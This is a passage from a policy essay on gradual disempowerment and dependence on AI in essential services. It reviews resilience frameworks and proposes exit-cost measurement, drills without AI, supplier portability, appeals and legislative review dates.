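The first premise has some recent support. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a report published by the German Informatics Society, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) describe AI as increasingly embedded in social, economic and physical infrastructure. They list path dependence and integration into infrastructure among the mechanisms that amplify AI's risks. Their evidence is a literature review and six interviews, two each on agriculture, oil and gas, and waste management. They present the interviews as illustrations and do not claim to show how common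 the patterns are.

They also cite figures on investment. The cost of training the most advanced models has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and a single model could cost more than $1 billion to train by 2027. The consultancy McKinsey forecasts that data-centre demand will rise from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 gigawatts in 2030, with AI making up around 70 per cent of the total. These figures indicate how much money and equipment owners will want to protect, and so how strong vested interests may become. They are a much weaker guide to how hard it would be to do without a particular system. A data centre that generates advertisements could close without interrupting any essential service, while a small program that assigns ambulances might be very hard to replace.

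Figures for the whole economy can be slow to show dependence on AI. An employee who cannot work without an AI system is still paid a wage, so dependence could deepen for years before it appeared in the labour share. The stable American labour share does suggest that the economy as a whole still depends heavily on people, which counts against the idea that disempowerment is already far advanced.

Schön and colleagues list the erosion of local and Indigenous knowledge among the harms of AI. This is relevant to the third premise, but it does not show that hardening caused this erosion or that workers in automated services are losing the ability to do their jobs by hand.

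A direct measure of dependence would be how much of its normal output a service could deliver after a day, a month and a year without AI, and how many people could still teach the work. Investment and the number of firms using AI don't measure dependence, because a firm may use AI every day and still manage well without it. The evidence for the first premise is therefore weakest on the extent of dependence.

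### Mapping global traps

Researchers at the Stockholm Resilience Centre have considered AI as one of several possible traps for humanity. In *Evolution of the polycrisis*, Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2023) define an Anthropocene trap as a global process that begins as a useful adaptation, later harms, or may harm, human well-being, and has a mechanism that makes it hard to escape. They use "polycrisis" to mean several interacting global crises.

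The researchers built the list by participatory mapping between 2020 and 2022. In a questionnaire at the centre, 28 respondents named 61 processes that might drive global change. After several seminars, ten co-authors proposed traps, which were merged and checked in two workshops to produce a list of 14. Three co-authors then assessed how far each trap had advanced, using published data, literature and their own judgement, with advice from the others.

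Their model has four phases. An innovation starts a new course, people scale it up and come to depend on it, global connections mask the early signs of harm, and finally a trapping mechanism makes escape very difficult. They judged that 12 of the 14 traps could be in the final phase, though four of these may only have reached the masking phase. They placed the other eight firmly in the final phase.

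"Technological autonomy", in which reliance on automation can backfire if the systems no longer match human needs, is one of the two traps they considered less advanced. They placed it between scaling and masking and judged it to be growing, citing rising investment and new forms of AI and robotics. They also rated how the traps affect one another. Technological autonomy would amplify eight others, and no trap amplifies more. They report 87 effects in total, but their 83 amplifying and 6 dampening effects add up to 89. The error is too small to change the pattern.

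The masking phase fits office B well. Its near-perfect record of service would hide the loss of its fallback until someone tried to withdraw.

The trapping mechanism for technological autonomy fits less well. It is "permanence", meaning that people rarely lose a technology altogether once they have invented it. But society can know how to build something without depending on it. Nuclear weapons, for example, have proved hard to uninvent, but hospitals can operate without them. The entrenchment argument is closer to another trap on the list, infrastructure lock-in, in which sunk costs keep a harmful system in use. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate that trap with fossil fuels.

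They also distinguish Anthropocene traps from rigidity traps. A rigidity trap is usually a fixed state, whereas an Anthropocene trap is a course of development that keeps pulling the system along. Growing reliance on AI may be more like an Anthropocene trap, since the tasks that people hand over change every year. If so, society might not be able to return to an earlier state, as a lake can, because the work that people used to do would no longer exist in the same form.

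Mapping of this kind can organise what informed people think, reveal possible connections and suggest what to measure, but it cannot establish how likely a trap is. The people who proposed the traps all work in the same tradition and also wrote the paper, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The 86 per cent is a share of their own list, which included only processes with a trapping mechanism, so a high share in or near the trapping phase is less surprising than it sounds. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues call the assessment a first step and invite scrutiny. Its judgement of AI dates from 2023 and may understate how far the scaling has gone since.

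A later preprint, *Artificial Intelligence in the polycrisis*, applies the framework to AI in more detail. It concludes that AI reinforces the 14 traps, including growth for its own sake, infrastructure lock-in, technological arms races and people's disconnection from nature, but could also help to counteract them through better information, greater efficiency and ecological research. It attributes this mixed effect to the institutions and economic structures in which AI is embedded. The finding on infrastructure lock-in is the most relevant here, but the preprint does not estimate the size of the effect.

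*Position* (2026), which argues for designing AI around the planet as well as people, similarly holds that no single technology causes these traps, though technologies that increase speed and scale often intensify them. It proposes that an AI system keep running only while its wider effects remain acceptable. This rule assumes the fifth premise is false, because reviewing a system's effects achieves little if nobody can accept the consequences of switching it off.

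### The case for hardening

Even if reliability can wear away fallback capacity, leaving essential services a little fragile to keep people in practice would be a poor way to protect human influence. Outages first hurt the people with the least to spare, who are also the people gradual disempowerment threatens most. A household with savings can wait a week for an insurance payment, but one without savings may miss the rent.

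Fragility also causes large losses in the claims office example. Over 20 years, office A misses 40,000 claims in outages, as many as it would miss in a full 100-day withdrawal from AI. Office B misses 1,850 in outages. Counting losses from both outages and withdrawals, A does better than B only if it withdraws from AI more often than about once in 27 years. Office C does better than both, but it has to pay 35 salaries and keep the staff in practice.

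Fragile services may speed up the loss of influence. A serious failure gives the authorities a reason to take emergency powers, as Flint's deficits did. The quickest remedy may be to give more control to the largest AI company, since it is the one with spare capacity. Kulveit and colleagues' warning about rescues also applies, because a state that saves a failing service may gain power over its users.

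Deliberate attacks are another reason to harden infrastructure. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect AI to make it easier for terrorists to carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A service left vulnerable to failure is also vulnerable to these attacks, and an attacker who can shut it down has more influence over it than the public does.

The same paper also contains a case in which hardening itself could remove a check. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states can deter one another from a reckless bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the project, for example with a cyberattack or a strike on its data centres. The threat works because sabotage is relatively easy, so data centres that could withstand any attack would weaken it, however many trained clerks the public services employed. But governments hold this check over rival governments.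 It gives ordinary people little control over the AI in their own hospitals or courts, and carrying out the threat might shut those services down.

Some forms of hardening make exit easier. If office B's first provider raises its prices or behaves badly, the office can move its claims to the second without missing any, provided the second has enough capacity. Office A would miss 400 claims for each day the switch took. Open standards also help, by letting customers take their data and procedures elsewhere. So do open-weight models, because customers can run them on their own machines, where no supplier can switch them off remotely.

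These measures make it easier to leave a supplier, though not necessarily to leave AI. Jedlička recounts how Britain settled its railway "gauge war" by law in 1846, and how the Civil War hastened the spread of a single gauge in the United States, where there had been more than 20. A common gauge lets a freight company switch railways, but it also makes rail as a whole more useful and therefore harder to give up. A common standard for AI could likewise free offices from dependence on any one company while deepening their reliance on the technology.

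The kind of exit that matters depends on where influence has gone. If one company has too much power over a public service, several suppliers and open standards may be enough to restore the balance. If people no longer take part in the decisions at all, changing suppliers does not fix that, and only human fallback keeps withdrawal possible. Competition makes this fallback hard to maintain. Office C pays for 35 staff that its rivals do without, and governments face similar pressure if, as Hendrycks and colleagues predict, national strength comes to depend on adopting AI successfully.

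### What a pause can show

How strongly the 2026 pauses at AI laboratories suggest that people can still withdraw from AI depends on what the laboratories paused. Training produces the next model, while inference runs a finished model for its users. A laboratory can stop training and leave all its existing models running, in which case a hospital or claims office that uses them would see no change. Such a pause shows that a developer can slow the growth of AI, which bears on how quickly the first premise comes true. It does not test the fifth premise, because nobody has to work without AI.

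A pause in inference would be more informative, but only if it covered models that customers were using. Stopping an unreleased model would again interrupt nothing outside the laboratory. A public service that lost its usual model and kept running might have switched to another one, which would be good evidence that it could leave a supplier but not that it could manage without AI.

A pause tests reversibility only if it interrupts an essential service that normally relies on AI, and if someone records who did the work, how much of it they completed and who went without the service. An announcement that a laboratory has paused does not contain this information. Without such records, the 2026 pauses neither confirm nor refute the entrenchment argument.

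A voluntary pause is also the company's own decision, so it does not show that claimants, patients or voters could force one. The gradual disempowerment argument is about the influence of those groups.

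## What "resilience of what, to what, for whom" asks of AI governance

AI policy documents mostly use "resilience" for something a society should have more of. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harm from general-purpose AI, and sorts measures by these four functions. Against an AI-assisted biological attack, for example, screening orders for synthetic DNA helps a society resist, quarantine helps it absorb the attack, stockpiled vaccines help it recover, and stronger international biosecurity rules help it adapt.

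Bengio and colleagues call current efforts uneven and largely untested. Organisations have fairly mature procedures for responding to cyberattacks, but tools that detect AI-generated content are at an early stage. There is little evidence of how well most measures work against harm from AI, and the examples Bengio and colleagues give come from experience with older risks.

The definition suits sudden events better than gradual ones, because a society can lose influence over its services without any shock to absorb or recover from. Bengio and colleagues extend the four functions to job losses through unemployment insurance, retraining and lifelong learning. These measures help workers adjust to whatever role AI takes in the economy, but give them no more say over that role. Gradual disempowerment would take away something closer to "collective autonomy", which the same work's glossary defines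 as a group's effective capacity to form and act on shared beliefs, values and goals.

### Scoring a country and a company

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to measure a country's resilience to AI risks. They divide resilience into vulnerability, the background conditions that make harm more likely; coping capacity, the means of responding straight after a shock; and adaptive capacity, the longer-term measures to prevent shocks or prepare for them. They look for measurable indicators of each. For cyberattacks, a country's reliance on digital services could indicate vulnerability, its supply of security specialists coping capacity, and its security standards adaptive capacity.

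A trial on Australia used public data to examine cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks. It found room for improvement in medical stockpiles and the cybersecurity workforce. The trial was exploratory and did not attempt an overall score. The main difficulty was judging whether Australia's results were good enough without a defined ideal level of resilience or comparable scores for other countries. Many of the sources were rankings, and a country can rank above its neighbours and still be badly prepared.

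Gandhi and colleagues note a tension between coping, which preserves a system's structure, and transformation, which may require replacing it. They count transformation as part of adaptive capacity, and their suggested indicators for it include AI-driven threat prediction and AI-enabled disaster monitoring. Ecologists use "transformation" to mean replacing an unacceptable system, but under these indicators a country could score higher on transformation by relying more heavily on AI. That may be a good defence against hackers, but the score would not measure whether the country could still do without the AI. Gandhi and colleagues leave chronic over-reliance and the loss of skills to future work.

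Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extend the framework to companies that deploy AI agents, which are systems that plan and use tools to complete tasks, in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*. They chose 16 indicators and used keyword searches to find 142 relevant passages in 21 public Microsoft documents. Coverage was strongest on measures that fit the company's products, such as giving each agent a verifiable identity, testing capabilities and providing security tools. It was weakest on fixed limits on what the company will deploy, emergency shutdown, redress for people an agent has harmed, and disclosure of incidents, where a commitment could conflict with commercial interests. "Remediation" in the documents generally means fixing a security problem, not compensating anyone.

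The method captures only what a company discloses, and Microsoft may have unpublished safeguards. Simons and colleagues are also inconsistent about emergency intervention. They write that the documents do not cover it, yet they cite automated containment and checks that stop risky actions as evidence of it. The safer finding is that the documents contain no commitment to shut agents down in an emergency.

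None of the 16 indicators measures whether a customer could stop using the agents. Simons and colleagues suggest, as a possible example of transformation, a control platform that reshapes society by enabling widespread use of trusted agents. Such a platform might make every agent safer but leave its customers more dependent. They do recognise that a company's resilience can conflict with society's, and give the hypothetical example of a recession-proof tobacco company. They also warn that "resilience" can become a buzzword that shifts responsibility onto the people who have to adjust.

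### Who pays for resilience, and for what

Much of the money for AI resilience comes from AI companies. Bengio and colleagues list $50 million from OpenAI for causes such as AI literacy and economic opportunity, $10 million from Anthropic for research and policy ideas on AI's economic impact, and a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI. Together these come to about 0.2 per cent of the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but technical work on AI resilience is only one of the causes the pledge covers. The UK AI Security Institute, a public funder, has awarded grants of up to £200,000 each, up to £4 million in total.

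Bengio and colleagues attribute underinvestment in resilience to incentives. Its benefits are spread across society, so each company or agency gains too little from paying for it. Who funds the research probably creates a more specific gap, because an AI company has commercial reasons to pay for research on fake images or retraining, but hardly any to pay for research on how its customers could leave. That doesn't make the research it funds biased, but governments may have to pay for the research on leaving.

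Governments have begun to treat data centres as critical infrastructure. The UK gave them that status in September 2024, and the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity places data-centre and cloud providers in a sector of high criticality. These measures are meant to keep data centres running through attacks and outages. This is reasonable, since hospitals and payment systems may depend on them, but it does not address whether a hospital could work without them.

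### Three things that could be resilient

A public service that relies on AI can be resilient in one respect and fragile in another. The AI service is resilient if the model keeps producing outputs, and the public function is resilient if people still get what the service exists to provide. People's capacity to set and change collective goals is resilient if they can still decide what the service is for.

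*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control in a way that fits this capacity, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Most discussions of losing control concern people who can no longer constrain an AI system. On this definition, people can also lose control while every AI system works as intended, if they can no longer revise the goals those systems serve. For example, an organisation that bought an expensive AI system to pursue certain goals may keep those goals, even if nobody would choose them again, because replacing the system would cost too much.

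Suppose an agency pays households a monthly benefit. Each month, 5 per cent of them have a change in income or family that affects the payment, and an AI system calculates the new amounts. A second supplier and a second data centre would help to keep the AI running. If both suppliers failed, the agency could use an ordinary program to repeat last month's payments. In the first month, 95 per cent of existing recipients would still get the right amount. If the changes fell on households at random, that share would drop to 86 per cent in the third month and 54 per cent in the twelfth. New applicants, who may need the money most, would get nothing.

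Repeating payments therefore protects the public function fairly well in a short outage but badly in a long withdrawal, when the agency needs people to process the 5,000 changes a month. If a caseworker can decide four cases a day, or 80 a month, processing the changes takes 63 caseworkers, plus others for new applicants.

Even with these caseworkers, people might be unable to change the benefit's goals. Suppose parliament abolishes a penalty for couples who live together. Someone has to find out how the system applies the penalty, remove it and check the results. If only the supplier can do this, parliament depends on the supplier's timetable and price. But an AI system that staff can re-instruct in a week may make the benefit easier to reform than an old program nobody dares to change.

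| Resilience of what | To what | For whom | Useful measures | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI service | Faults, attacks, a supplier's failure | The agency and its suppliers | Second supplier, second data centre | Hours of downtime |
| Benefit payments | Outages and deliberate withdrawal of AI | Households that need the money | Repeat payments, trained caseworkers | Share of households paid correctly and on time without AI |
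| The capacity to set and change goals | High exit cost, lost expertise, pressure from suppliers | Claimants, voters and their representatives | Readable rules, appeals, the right to alter the system | Time from a vote to correct payments under the new rule |

A regulator that recorded only downtime would reward the agency for its second data centre and might never notice that the caseworkers had gone.

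### Measuring the way out

A regulator could begin by requiring essential services to measure their exit cost. The benefit agency would report how many households it could pay correctly after a day, a month and a year without AI, and what a full withdrawal would cost. It would need to test these figures, because people judge their own dependence on AI poorly. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) recounts a randomised trial in which software developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, but estimated that the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so its speeds are out of date, but the gap between estimate and measurement is still a reason to test.

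Output from before the AI arrived is also an unreliable guide. Chin and colleagues describe an experiment in which people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant until the researchers removed it without warning. These people then solved 57 per cent of the test problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had the assistant. Solving fraction problems is very different from applying benefit law, but the result suggests that some people may do worse after losing AI than if they had never used it.

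The agency would pay for the measurement, and could game it by assuming that all its former staff would return at once. The closest existing rule is probably the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and insurers since January 2025. It requires exit plans for technology suppliers that support critical functions. But a bank can comply by planning to move to another supplier, so its plan need not estimate the cost of giving up AI.

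Drills without AI would test the agency's estimate and keep its staff in practice. If each of the 63 caseworkers decided cases by hand for one day a month, they would process 252 changes, about 5 per cent of the total. The agency would have to fund the drill, which would take the working time of about three full-time employees. Managers could inflate the results by announcing the drill early, choosing easy cases or letting staff consult another AI system, so an outside body should pick the day and the cases.

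Difficult cases matter because averages can hide them. Klarna, a payments company, reported that its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with 11 minutes for staff. According to Chin and colleagues, service then deteriorated drastically, especially in unusual cases, and the company committed to rehiring people. Klarna could probably reverse course because many people can do customer service, whereas far fewer know benefit law. Preparation also matters because, as Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, decision-makers are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know that society is prepared for it.

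To measure retained skill, a regulator should count the staff who have recently decided a full range of cases without AI and made few errors, as well as those who can teach the work. A simple headcount would include people who have only ever approved the AI's decisions. Supervising AI is different from deciding cases, and people can be overconfident about it. In an experiment that Schieferdecker cites, participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

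Taxpayers would pay to maintain these skills in a public agency. A private firm would pay for them itself, which would put it at a disadvantage unless the rule also applied to its competitors. Either could pass the check without maintaining the skills by making the annual test easy. Aviation offers a partial precedent. In 2013, after finding an increase in manual flying errors, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged but did not require airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand.

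### Changing suppliers

Portability is the ability to move work from one supplier to another. Schieferdecker describes three kinds of lock-in that reduce it. An organisation's programs may be tied to one platform, its infrastructure to one provider, or its way of producing software to one AI model and the tools around it. This last kind, software production lock-in, arises from proprietary interfaces, data stored in one supplier's format, and staff who know only one set of tools.

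Software production lock-in could affect the benefit agency even if AI never decided a claim. The agency's fallback is a program that repeats last month's payments, and if AI agents write and maintain it, the fallback will eventually depend on AI too. The program may run for months without the agents, but there may be nobody at the agency who can repair it.

A regulator could test portability by asking a second supplier to take over a sample of real work using only what the agency can export. The regulator would record the time, cost and errors. The current supplier could pay for the export and the agency for the trial. The current supplier could game the test by handing over the data without the instructions, tests and records of past decisions needed to use it. The agency could also game it by naming two suppliers that resell the same model.

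There may be few real alternatives. Chin and colleagues report an estimate that three companies supplied 88 per cent of the market for business access to large language models by late 2025. They suggest duties that increase with a company's systemic importance, as capital requirements do for the largest banks. The bank rules have five levels, and regulators keep the highest empty to deter banks from growing into it.

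The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud providers to remove obstacles for customers who want to switch providers. In June 2026, the European Commission presented a Technological Sovereignty Package that treats chips, cloud and AI infrastructure, and software as connected parts of one strategy. Schieferdecker understands sovereignty as the ability to choose between alternatives and switch when necessary, which doesn't require self-sufficiency. Schieferdecker considers it an open question whether the current political momentum will reduce Europe's dependence.

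### Appeals and expiry dates

People affected by an AI system can influence it when they can contest its decisions. A regulator could record how long appeals take, how many succeed, and whether a successful appeal also leads the agency to correct other households' payments. The agency should pay for appeals, because a fee would exclude the poorest claimants. A low number of appeals may mean that claimants are satisfied, unaware of their rights or resigned.

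An agency could reduce the number by making the form difficult, or let its reviewers approve whatever the AI decided. The regulator could detect careless review by planting cases with known errors. Having several stages of approval does not ensure careful review. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea caused public outrage with a slogan that staff had produced with the help of AI. Seven people took part in the four-stage approval process, but some reportedly signed without opening the attachments, and someone added the slogan later without approval.

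The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions that computers make alone and that significantly affect people. Where it permits such decisions, it generally requires safeguards, such as a way to obtain human review. These safeguards protect individual claimants but don't give them a collective say over the rules the AI applies.

Review dates could provide some of that say. A legislature would let an agency delegate decisions to AI for a fixed period, and the permission would lapse unless the legislature renewed it. The UK's Coronavirus Act 2020 set a two-year limit on most of its powers and required a vote in the House of Commons every six months. The Commons voted to continue them each time, so a scheduled vote can easily become a formality.

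If the agency needs 18 months to train caseworkers and the permission ends in 12, legislators have little choice but to renew it. The regulator should therefore check whether the service could operate without AI by the review date, and publish the results of drills and appeals before the vote. Ministers could still game the process by putting many permissions into one vote. The process would mainly take up legislators' time, but suppliers may also charge more for contracts that could end early.

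### Three objections

Duplicate capacity can be expensive. If each of the 63 caseworkers costs £50,000 a year, the agency pays £3.15 million, or £31.50 per household, which it could spend on higher benefits instead. If the caseworkers do useful work between drills, such as hearing appeals, visiting claimants and handling complicated cases, the only additional expense is the drills, at about £1.60 per household. The actual cost depends on how much of this other work the agency needs. Even the lower cost would be hard to justify for a service that people can easily do without, so regulators should reserve the full set of checks for services whose interruption would cause serious harm.

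A manual fallback may also be less safe than the AI. Suppose the AI gets 1 per cent of cases wrong and caseworkers get 4 per cent wrong. The monthly drill would then cause seven or eight additional errors. The agency could avoid most of them by letting caseworkers decide first and comparing their decisions with the AI's before it pays anyone. In intensive care or air traffic control, where one mistake can kill, staff should practise on simulators, although a simulator is a weaker test of how they would cope if the AI were really withdrawn. The objection to manual fallbacks will become stronger if AI keeps improving and people do not. But a low average error rate can conceal serious mistakes about one group, and the fallback need not be entirely manual. An older program or a simpler model may be safer than either the faulty AI or an unpractised caseworker.

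The last objection is that if an AI system is easy to withdraw, people in power can abuse that. A government might withdraw a system that pays all claimants by the same rules because it wants loyal officials to decide who gets money. It might also threaten withdrawal to make a supplier change the system's answers. Easy withdrawal benefits whoever has the authority to order it, and that may not be the claimants.

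Requiring several bodies to agree would make abuse harder, but it would also obstruct a justified withdrawal. A compromise would let the regulator suspend the AI briefly on its own authority, with published reasons, and require a vote of the legislature for anything longer. The time limit should depend on how well the fallback works. At the benefit agency, repeating the previous payment is right for 95 per cent of existing recipients in the first month, so a one-month suspension would be tolerable if caseworkers dealt with new applicants. A year-long suspension would require the full staff of caseworkers.
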